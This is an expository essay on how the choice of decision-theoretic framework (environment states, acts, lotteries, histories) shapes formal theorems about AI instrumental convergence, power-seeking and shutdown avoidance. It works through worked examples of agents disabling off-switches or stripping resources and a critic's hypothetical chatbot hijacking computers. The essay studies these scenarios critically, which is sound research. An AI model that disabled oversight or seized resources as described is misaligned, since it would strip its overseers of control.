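# Choosing a decision-theoretic framework for formal results on AI goal-seeking: states, acts and propositions

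## What a formal result about AI goals has to assume

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue some of the same means. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, such as curing a disease or making paperclips. The means that writers most often propose are staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power. If the claim is true, people can predict something worrying about a very capable AI agent while knowing almost nothing about what it wants, which is why the claim matters so much in arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems, using decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and desires.

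Anyone who wants to prove a theorem about an AI's goals must first settle what the agent's preferences are about. They might be about configurations of the world that the agent moves through, the agent's acts, lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), whole histories, or propositions (anything that can be true or false). This choice usually takes a few lines of definitions, but the result depends heavily on it.

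### Two claims under one name

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) contains the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom writes that some instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The plainest case is self-preservation, since an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. We can therefore infer little about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, though we may still be able to infer something about how it will pursue them.

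Bostrom's thesis involves an inference from the claim that power, resources and the like would probably be useful to an agent to the claim that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow separates these claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he does not plan to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something useful depends on what it takes to get it, the risks, and what else the agent could do. Thorstad (2026) draws the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

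One reply is that a superintelligent agent could gain power with few drawbacks, which would close the gap between the two claims. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so a claim that there are few drawbacks is a claim about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. That seems right about drawbacks themselves, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, which depends on skill and which greater capability could reduce.

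Only the second claim bears on what an agent will do, and the formal results are about that claim. But it doesn't specify how much power the agent would seek. Thorstad points out that an argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

### A small decision with numbers

The example used throughout is an AI agent that can disable its off-switch or leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can disable its switch or let a human turn it off. That robot aims to serve the human but is unsure what the human wants, which gives it a positive incentive to leave the human in control if the human is reasonably rational. The example here leaves the agent's goals unspecified.

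Suppose an agent works overnight in a laboratory and decides in the evening whether to leave the switch alone. There is a 30 per cent chance that the operators press the switch before midnight, and pressing it has an effect only if the agent has left it alone. If the agent is still running at midnight, it has time to catalogue samples or translate papers, but not both, and it does whichever it prefers.

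The usual way to score its options is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results:

$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,u(W)$$

Here $W$ is a world, meaning a way things might turn out, and $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ supposing the agent does $A$. The orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, and this rule is the main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

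An agent might assign a utility of 1 to cataloguing, 0.4 to translating and 0 to being off. If it disables the switch, it is sure to reach midnight and catalogue, so its expected utility is 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent disables it.

Suppose a second agent dislikes working beyond its operators' reach. It gives 1 to cataloguing with the switch intact, only 0.6 to cataloguing with the switch disabled, and less than that to translating with the switch disabled. (The 0.6 means that the agent would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of its best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of its worst.) This agent leaves the switch alone, because doing so still scores 0.7 and disabling it now scores only 0.6. Yet disabling it would raise the chance of getting the samples catalogued from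 0.7 to 1, just as it does for the first agent, so Gallow's first claim is true of both agents and the second is true of only one.

The second agent's preference was possible only because its outcomes recorded the condition of the switch. If the outcomes had been just "catalogued", "translated" and "off", nobody could have written that preference down. What outcomes can record depends on the framework, or decision-theoretic ontology, which is the choice of what kinds of thing an agent's beliefs and preferences are about. A decision rule then picks an option based on those beliefs and preferences.

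A framework is easy to confuse with a decision rule, since people call both "decision theory". Rival rules can share Gallow's formula above but interpret it differently. Evidential decision theorists read $P_A(W)$ as the probability of $W$ conditional on the agent's doing $A$. Causal decision theorists read it as how likely $W$ would be to result if the agent were to do $A$. Suppose the operators have already decided whether to press the switch by testing copies of the same agent. Leaving the switch alone might then be good evidence that they don't plan to press it, and lower the probability of a press to 10 per cent, although nothing the agent does this evening can alter their plan. Suppose also that a third agent gives 0.8 to cataloguing with the switch disabled and otherwise shares the second agent's utilities. On the evidential reading, leaving the switch alone scores 0.9, so the agent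 should prefer it to disabling the switch, which scores 0.8. On the causal reading, leaving it alone scores only 0.7, so the agent should disable it. The two readings therefore give opposite recommendations within the same framework and with the same utilities.

### Drawing the goals at random

We can't yet say what agents in general would do, because we could invent utilities that favour either option. Most results in the formal literature get around this with the same method, which is to fix a decision, treat the agent's utilities as unknown, draw them from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance, and work out how likely each option is to be best.

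Authors differ over what "favours no outcome" requires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires permutation symmetry, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves their joint probability unchanged. Two further conditions rule out gaps in the distribution and agents indifferent to everything. Tarsney calls an expected-utility maximiser with such utilities a random agent. Gallow requires that the utilities of all worlds have the same mean, that each be distributed symmetrically about that mean, and that learning some of them give no information about the others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count how many ways of reshuffling a set of rewards make one option better than another.

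The coarse description of the laboratory has three outcomes: catalogued, translated and off. Disabling the switch removes a 30 per cent chance of ending up off, so it is the better option whenever the agent likes at least one of the jobs more than being off. Ties aside, each outcome is by symmetry equally likely to be a random agent's favourite. Being off is therefore the favourite with probability 1/3, and the agent disables the switch with probability 2/3. With nine jobs instead of two, the probability of disabling it would be 9/10. These figures come from there being more things to do when running than when off, not from an assumed survival instinct.

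Such a number depends on drawing the agent's goals at random, which represents ignorance about those goals, not how developers choose them. Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform it. Thorstad objects more strongly that an agent acts on the utilities it has, not on permutations of them, so counting permutations does not by itself show how any actual agent will behave. The results are most plausible as claims about what to expect by default, before we know anything about how the agent acquired its goals, and Tarsney uses them this way. Tarsney also acknowledges that expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, though one about instrumental rationality and not about the agent's goals.

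Gallow randomises the agent's desires but not the decision it faces, because he says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over all the decisions an agent might face. Someone therefore has to specify the decision, and in doing so they settle what counts as an outcome.

### The off-switch described three ways

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of environment states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The laboratory would have states such as "evening, switch working", "cataloguing, switch disabled" and "off". "Off" is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads back to it. Rewards attach to states, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards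 counting for less. The agent can therefore prefer states where the switch works, but it can care about having left the switch alone only through the states that follow. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power in this framework.

A second description takes its preferences to be about acts, in the sense of Leonard Savage's theory of 1954. Savage divides the problem into states of nature, which the agent does not control, and consequences, which it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of nature, or in other words a row of a table:

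| | Operators will press | Operators will not press |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | a job done, switch disabled | a job done, switch disabled |
| Leave it alone | off | a job done, switch intact |

The agent compares whole rows. It assigns probabilities to the columns but not to its own choice of row. The probability of each column must also not depend on which row the agent picks. This condition would fail if, say, tampering with the switch alarmed the operators into pressing it.

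The third description, from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, uses only propositions, such as "the operators press the switch", "the samples get catalogued" and "I disable the switch". The agent has a degree of belief in each proposition and finds each more or less desirable. Its acts differ from other propositions only in that it can make them true. The agent can think a press is more likely given that it disables the switch, and it can like or dislike disabling the switch in itself, without anyone having to redraw the table.

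The word "state" means different things in reinforcement learning and in Savage's theory. In reinforcement learning, being off is a state, and the agent's actions help determine whether it gets there. In Savage's theory, being off is a consequence rather than a state of nature, because the agent has some control over it. The operators' intention to press, which the agent can only guess at, would be a state of nature. So "the agent prefers states with more options" makes sense for a Markov decision process but is close to nonsense for a Savage table, where nobody chooses which state of nature obtains. In what follows, "environment state" has the reinforcement learning meaning and "state of nature" has Savage's.

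These differences can change the calculated probability. The figure of 2/3 came from outcomes that left out the condition of the switch. Including it gives five outcomes: off, and each of the two jobs with the switch disabled or intact. If the five utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that disabling is best falls to 0.585. (The better of two such draws exceeds a number $x$ with probability $1-x^2$, and here $x$ is 0.3 times the utility of being off plus 0.7 times the better of the two jobs with the switch intact.) If the agent cares only about which act it performs, there are two utilities to draw, and the probability is 1/2.

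The probability that a random agent disables the switch can fall further. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If being off means a choice among ten such states, the probability on the coarse description is 2/12, and the bias towards survival becomes a bias towards shutdown. Thorstad takes this to be a dilemma. Either designers can remove the threat by building a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

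Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* is an earlier answer to the worry that results about power depend on how we choose to describe an agent's situation. Turner argues that the task's dynamics and the agent's encoding of its inputs and actions fix the model. The suggestion that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is secretly five googolplex different states is then a false claim about that encoding. But Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once, so Turner and Thorstad agree that the result changes with the set of states. Turner's answer works well for a game-playing program whose encoding anyone can inspect. It helps less with a future agent whose encoding nobody knows, or one whose preferences are about something other than its inputs. For those agents, the description is a further assumption that needs as much defence as any assumption about their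 goals.

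## Preferences over states of the environment

The best-known theorems about power-seeking assume that an agent cares about the environment states it passes through and about nothing else. That assumption comes in with the Markov decision process, the reinforcement learning model introduced above, whose sets of states and actions the theorems take to be finite. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state, and its value starting from state $s$ is

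$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. From every state, an optimal policy has the highest value any policy can attain.

Tarsney points out that adding up rewards in this way assumes something fairly specific about final goals. An agent that tires of cataloguing after a week fits the model only if the states record how long it has been cataloguing, and one that wants to have kept a promise fits only if the states record the promise.

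We can also compute the sum by counting how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits, then multiplying each count by the reward there and adding the results. Turner and colleagues call the list of counts a state visit distribution. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the agent's goals, so we can work out which visit distributions are available from a state without knowing those goals. Together, these distributions describe everything the agent can do from that state.

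### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take the best value attainable from a state under each reward function and average it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of an optimal policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front makes the weights on future visits add up to 1. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition doesn't involve other people.

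Removing chance events from the laboratory example leaves a graph small enough to work through. In the evening the agent either allows shutdown and is off for ever, or stays on and starts cataloguing. While cataloguing, it can carry on or switch permanently to translating. Let the rewards for being off, cataloguing and translating be $o$, $c$ and $t$, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once off, the agent stays off, so the POWER of "off" is the average of one draw, 1/2. From "cataloguing", the agent can get the larger of $c$ and $t$ from the next step on, so the POWER there is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. Since 2/3 is greater than 1/2, the agent seeks more power by staying on than by allowing shutdown.

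Whether staying on is also the better choice depends on the reward function. Per step, allowing shutdown is worth $o$, and staying on is worth $(1-\gamma)c+\gamma\max(c,t)$ because the agent must catalogue in its first step. Since $o$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it falls below any number $x$ in that range with probability $x$. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the average value of staying on, $1/2+\gamma/6$. This is 0.5 for an agent that looks only one step ahead ($\gamma=0$) and 0.65 at $\gamma=0.9$, and it approaches 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

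### How swapping rewards proves the theorem

The theorem itself doesn't need uniform draws, or any particular distribution. Start by listing the futures that each option leaves open. After shutdown there is one, "off for ever". After staying on there are two that matter, "catalogue for ever" and "catalogue once, then translate for ever". Now swap the labels "off" and "cataloguing". The one future after shutdown turns into "catalogue for ever", which was already available to an agent that stays on. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the larger set of futures contains a copy of the smaller. (The relabelling must swap states in pairs, so that doing it twice restores the original labels.)

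Next, swapping the rewards of "off" and "cataloguing" turns any reward function that makes shutdown strictly better into one that makes staying on strictly better. After the swap, cataloguing for ever is worth exactly what being off was worth before, and vice versa. Being off was worth more before the swap, because shutdown beat every option that involved staying on.

Swapping twice restores the original reward function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on. So among all the permutations of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. No general pairing works in the other direction, because "catalogue once, then translate for ever" has no counterpart after shutdown.

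"At least as many" is weaker than it sounds, because it permits ties. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1/2 and the rewards are 10, 4 and 0, which can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown is best in the two cases where "off" gets the 10, and staying on is best in the other four. If the 4 becomes a 6, each option is best in three cases. An agent with 6 for being off, 0 for cataloguing and 10 for translating now prefers shutdown, because a step of cataloguing lowers the average reward of the other route to 5. The theorem does rule out any set of rewards for which more permutations favour shutdown than staying on.

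The requirement of an exact copy is also hard to meet. Suppose the agent had to pass through a charging station before starting either job. No swap of labels turns "off for ever" into "charge once, then catalogue for ever", so the argument fails. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and prove a further theorem for agents that maximise average reward over the long run. For such agents, only the state they end up staying in matters, and here they could stay off or stay in either job. It follows that for any single state in which an agent could stay for ever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually a state of that kind, which is why they conclude that such agents tend to avoid it.

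The result is not true by definition, even though power is the ability to get what you want. Turner and colleagues give a graph in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet with uniform random rewards, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. POWER is an average, so it rises with the size of the rewards within reach, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on which option is better, not on how much better it is. The link between having power and seeking it therefore depends on the structure of the environment, which has to be checked.

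### Resources without random goals

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a result about resources without assuming that goals are drawn at random. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent acts in every region at each step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates to it, and an action can consume or produce resources. Utility is a sum with one term for each region, and each term depends only on that region's final state.

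Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action there a cheap lunch if it gives back all the resources it borrows and produces new ones at some point. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. They prove that if the resources gained allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in the region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If the best result elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 14 with them, an agent for which the region's condition changes the total value by at most 3 will still take resources from it.

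The theorems guarantee that the agent takes something, but not how much. To study the amount, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe of bits, where an agent that wants as many 1s as possible can burn a bit for energy and use the energy to flip another. If enough 0s remain elsewhere to be worth flipping, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. It also interferes with a region it does care about, burning the bits there or setting them to 1, with at most one 0 left over.

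This addresses the worry about humans more directly than the theorems about shutdown do, but it limits the preferences the model can represent. The agent can care about the stripping of a region only through the region's final state. Unless that state records who did the stripping, the model cannot represent an agent that would accept a stripped region but refuse to strip it itself.

### Agents that do not optimise

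Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, respond to a common complaint about the theorem of Turner and colleagues, that no real agent follows an optimal policy, by showing that the result depends less on optimality than it seemed to. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a probability of choosing each outcome. Their example is the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost (which kills the player), a cherry and an apple. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in that order, a maximiser picks the ghost. If the ghost's utility is swapped with the cherry's, it picks the cherry, and if it is swapped with the apple's, it picks the apple. These two swaps therefore turn each utility function that leads to death into two others that lead to survival.

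They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swaps like these reliably redirect it. If each permutation of the parameter that leads to the first set has $n$ partners that lead to the second, and no two permutations share a partner, then at least $n$ times as many permutations lead to the second set as to the first. The proof doesn't require the procedure to choose well. An agent that minimises utility is retargetable, and so is a simple learning algorithm that tries out actions and then repeats whichever seemed best. A procedure whose behaviour doesn't depend on its parameter is not retargetable.

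Incompetence can also prevent retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the older learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room. No rearrangement of the rewards can make DQN seek anything beyond that room, because it never gets there. They speculate that more capable training methods are more retargetable, and so more prone to power-seeking. That's plausible, but it concerns what a method could train an agent to do, not which rewards people will use.

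The same game shows that a result can depend on the framework even when the environment and the method of counting stay the same. At the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If an agent's rewards attach to these actions, at least four times as many permutations favour some other action as favour going down. Suppose that every action except down is fatal. Most reward functions favour going down and surviving if rewards attach to the situations that come later, but most still favour one of the fatal actions if rewards attach to the immediate action.

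### Histories of observations and histories of actions

In a smaller example, an agent makes three moves. The first either ends its influence or keeps it. If the agent keeps its influence, each of the other two moves turns a lamp red or green. Otherwise, the lamp stays dark whatever the agent does.

Suppose first that utility depends on the history of observations, meaning everything the agent sees from start to finish. Ending its influence leaves the agent one possible history (dark-dark), while keeping it leaves four (red-red, red-green, green-red and green-green). If the five utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so ending influence is optimal with probability 1/5.

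If utility depends on actions as well as observations, an agent without influence has four possible histories, because it still chooses between red and green twice even though the lamp stays dark. The count is then four against four, and the probability is 1/2. If utility depends only on the lamp's final colour, as it would for an agent that stays in its last state forever and maximises average reward, the count is one against two.

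| Utility depends on | Outcomes after ending influence | Outcomes after keeping it | Probability that ending it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The gap between the rows widens with more moves. With ten lamp moves instead of two, the figure for observation histories falls to 1 in 1,025, while the figures for final colour and for action-observation histories do not change.

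These numbers fit Turner's analysis of a similar environment, in which an agent flips the pixels of an image that it sees through a webcam. Turner finds strong convergence over observation histories, moderate convergence over states and none over action-observation histories. As before, a swap explains the difference. When histories include actions, we can pair every history that starts with one move with a history that starts with the other, and exchange their utilities. This turns any utility function that favours the first move into one that favours the second, and vice versa, so neither move is favoured more often. Turner thinks the best behaviour for a random utility function over action-observation histories would look like random twitching. Leaving the actions out breaks the symmetry, because it merges the four dark histories into one but keeps the four lit ones separate.

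The effect of adding detail to the outcomes depends on which detail is added. Going from the final colour to the whole observation history strengthens convergence, but adding the actions as well eliminates it.

That last step, though, depends on the convention that the agent goes on choosing after its influence has ended and that its utilities distinguish between choices that have no effect. Markov decision processes normally work this way, since every action remains available in a terminal state and leads back to it. But a switched-off agent makes no choices. If the agent stopped choosing once it lost its influence, it would have one history on that side even with actions included, and the probability would return to 1/5. So including actions removes convergence only when the agent has the same number of choices left on each side. Turner's argument also assumes a deterministic environment.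 With chance events, the result depends on the details.

### Can the environment contain a log of actions?

An observation can include a record of what the agent has just done. If every observation does, an observation history contains the same information as an action-observation history. An early objection to Turner's theorems used this fact. In its example, a student describes everything they do in a blog that nobody reads. If the state of the environment includes the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. (A complete log makes every decision a grand-world decision, one in which every world records the act chosen.) The graph unrolls into a tree with the same number of branches at every fork, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. Yet including the blog in the model looks like an arbitrary choice by the modeller.

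Turner at first accepted that results about power therefore depend on subjective modelling, but later adopted the view, described earlier, that the agent's encoding fixes the states. A critic replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. Turner answered that the encoding is a fact about how engineers build the agent. We may be uncertain about it, as we are about other facts, but we can't make it whatever we like.

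Turner seems to have the stronger position in this exchange when the aim is to predict a given agent. But if the encoding settles everything, as Turner's answer implies, a designer could remove the danger by adding a log of actions to the agent's input. Hardly anyone would trust such a measure, presumably because a trained agent's preferences would be unlikely to depend on most differences between logs, whereas the theorems weight all such differences equally.

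A second exchange concerned the same difficulty. The critic described a chatbot that works as a salesperson, in an environment where the state determines all the text it has written. Turner agreed that this environment is a regular tree and concluded that it has no instrumental convergence, since nothing that happens in the world can reduce the agent's ability to write more text. The critic had in mind a particular goal, the money that the customer eventually pays. The best text for that goal might hijack the customer's computer and then many others. Turner replied that one reward function might well have this effect, but convergence is a claim about most reward functions. The critic answered that a count over all possible reward functions has little relevance, because people are far more likely to give an agent a simple goal than an arbitrary one.

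Turner was right about the mathematics, but the critic's last point is persuasive. Turner later adopted a version of it, letting reward depend on only a few features of a state. In one example, the agent can go left to two dead ends, both marked with a triangle, or right to three, marked with circles and stars. Counting states guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour going right. If reward depends only on the shape where the agent is standing, the guarantee rises to two-thirds, because there is one shape on the left and two on the right. Likewise, if utility depends on the colours of the lamp but not on the log of actions, the probability of ending influence returns to 1/5, however much the state contains.

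This works only if swapping features in a plausible goal gives another plausible goal, and if the features are arranged in the right way. Suppose the features are an agent's coordinates on a grid, and that going left leads to a square at (−1, −1) while going right leads to one at (1, 1). An agent that gives both coordinates negative weight goes left, and it still goes left after we swap the two weights, so the swap doesn't establish a tendency to go right.

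Weighting goals by simplicity is harder to analyse. Suppose each extra bit in the shortest description of a reward function halves its probability. One defender of the theorems argued that a swap adds little to the description, so a simple reward function favouring shutdown would still have many almost equally simple partners that favour survival. The defender later withdrew this argument but still expected similar results to hold in practice. The problem is that a swap that takes only ten bits to describe can make the partner about a thousand times less probable than the original, and a few partners won't make up for that.

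Structured goals can therefore restore convergence, even in an environment with a log. But assuming that goals are structured means assuming something about what the agent wants, and drawing goals at random was meant to avoid such assumptions.

### From the theorems to real systems

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad's 2026 article raises three against Turner and colleagues, including the Dreamland dilemma.

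The work on features suggests how we can still count states even if an agent would value Dreamland's many harmless states alike. If the agent cares only about features that all the Dreamland states share, we should count the whole of Dreamland once. We should also merge any states outside Dreamland that differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. The new count may still favor survival, but showing this requires an argument about which features a real agent would care about.

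Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. On Thorstad's reading, they help to show that an agent already pursuing catastrophic goals would resist shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe must first show that agents are likely to pursue power far enough to cause catastrophe. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just a good position for achieving one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at the expense of others, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

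Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply part of what is missing, since their agent takes resources from a region that others may need. But their conclusion holds only if the agent cares little about that region compared with what it stands to gain. Thorstad asks for just this kind of claim about goals, so he seems right that the theorems don't establish the premise on their own.

The strongest objection comes from Thorstad, who asks why permutations of an agent's values should worry us unless the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2 will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would make it do something else. Thorstad himself, for example, values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of permutations that favour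 a crime from half to three-quarters, but it makes him no more likely to commit one.

The comparison is fair against anyone who treats the fraction of permutations as the probability that a particular trained agent will misbehave. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some permutations may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But the comparison may mislead because it relies on our background knowledge of how people come to have values and how seldom they rob pedestrians. We know much less about how training would shape the goals of an agent more capable than any yet built. Thorstad expects an intelligent agent with reasonable training data to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down, while Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train away a bad default tendency. The theorems can't settle this disagreement,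 because they contain no account of how an agent gets its goals. Turner and Tadepalli come closer, since the parameter in their results can be the reward function used in training and the outcome can be the resulting behaviour, but they still have to assume something about which reward functions people will choose.

Turner has become less confident that these results matter for real agents. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) reasoned that because most agent goals conflict with ours, a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction". In the same year, Turner and Tadepalli added a footnote distinguishing rewards from goals. Reward changes a network during training but need not produce an agent that tries to get reward. By May 2023, Turner regarded the analysis of observation and action histories as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because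 reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal. Turner now calls it a serious error not to have listened to a critic who objected years earlier that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would tell us little about real agents.

Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a utility function that an agent uses internally when it plans. On that reading, the states to count are the ones in the agent's own model of the world. Training produces that model, so knowing how engineers encoded the agent's inputs would no longer be enough to identify the states.

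## Preferences over acts and lotteries

Environment states are only one of the things on which a utility function can be defined. Economists and statisticians usually start with preferences alone. They take a class of options, state conditions that consistent preferences among them should meet, and prove that an agent whose preferences meet those conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. The agent ranks lotteries in one of the two classic theorems and acts in the other.

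### Lotteries with given probabilities

On the coarse description of the laboratory, leaving the switch alone is a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of being off and a 70 per cent chance of getting the samples catalogued. Disabling the switch gives cataloguing for certain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) consider an agent that ranks all lotteries over a set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. They assume four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

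- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a mixture of A with C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C.

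For a finite set of outcomes, an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

Continuity makes utilities measurable because it guarantees that gambles like the one used earlier to define the utility of 0.6 exist. The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary, since $a\,u+b$ represents the same preferences as $u$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Preferences over lotteries therefore determine the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes, but they don't provide a common scale for comparing two agents' utilities.

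The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues averages attainable value over many reward functions, so it depends on how each agent's utilities are scaled. Suppose half of the possible agents assign 1 to being off and 0 to cataloguing, and the other half do the reverse. The two outcomes then have the same average value. Multiplying the first group's utilities by ten changes none of their preferences, but it raises the average value of being off to 5 and leaves cataloguing at 0.5, though exactly half of the agents still prefer each. Rescaling can therefore make a claim about average attainable value false without affecting claims about what most agents would choose.

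Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. In an example from Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Independence forbids this pattern, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. A common defence of these people is that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing. If the outcomes are described in a way that records that difference, the conflict with independence disappears, but redescribing outcomes in this way causes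 difficulties in Savage's theory.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given. They may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, as Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains, but they must be set before the agent ranks anything. A lottery consists only of outcomes and their probabilities, so two acts that lead to the same lottery count as the same option. An agent can prefer one of these acts to the other only if the descriptions of the outcomes include how the agent reached them.

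### Savage's acts

Savage's 1954 theory derives the probabilities as well as the utilities. A more detailed version of the laboratory example shows how. The operators may press the switch before midnight, press it halfway through the night's work, or not press it at all. The agent's only job is cataloguing, which it does for as long as it is running.

| | Press before midnight | Press halfway | No press |
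|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | finished, switch disabled | finished, switch disabled | finished, switch disabled |
| Leave it alone | off | half finished | finished, switch intact |

As before, the columns are states of nature and the rows are acts. Write $f(s)$ for the consequence of act $f$ in state $s$. Savage's axioms concern the agent's ranking of acts:

- P1: the ranking is complete and transitive.
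- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, replacing those shared consequences with others, the same for both acts, does not change which act the agent prefers.
- P3: the agent ranks consequences the same way in every state, leaving aside states it is certain will not occur.
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
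- P5: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing what either act yields in any one of them would not alter the preference.

The sure-thing principle does the work that independence does for lotteries, and it is reasonable only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. P6 can hold only with infinitely many states, so a table with three columns illustrates the theory without strictly satisfying it. (With infinitely many consequences Savage also needs a seventh axiom.)

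The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$ over states, and a utility function $u$ over consequences that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that

$$f\succeq g\iff\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

where $f\succeq g$ means that the agent finds $f$ at least as good as $g$. The probabilities for the three columns might turn out to be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If the utilities are 0 for being off, 0.5 for half finished, 1 for finished with the switch intact and 0.6 for finished with it disabled, leaving the switch alone scores 0.65 and disabling it scores 0.6. Nobody feeds these numbers into the theory. They come out of the ranking.

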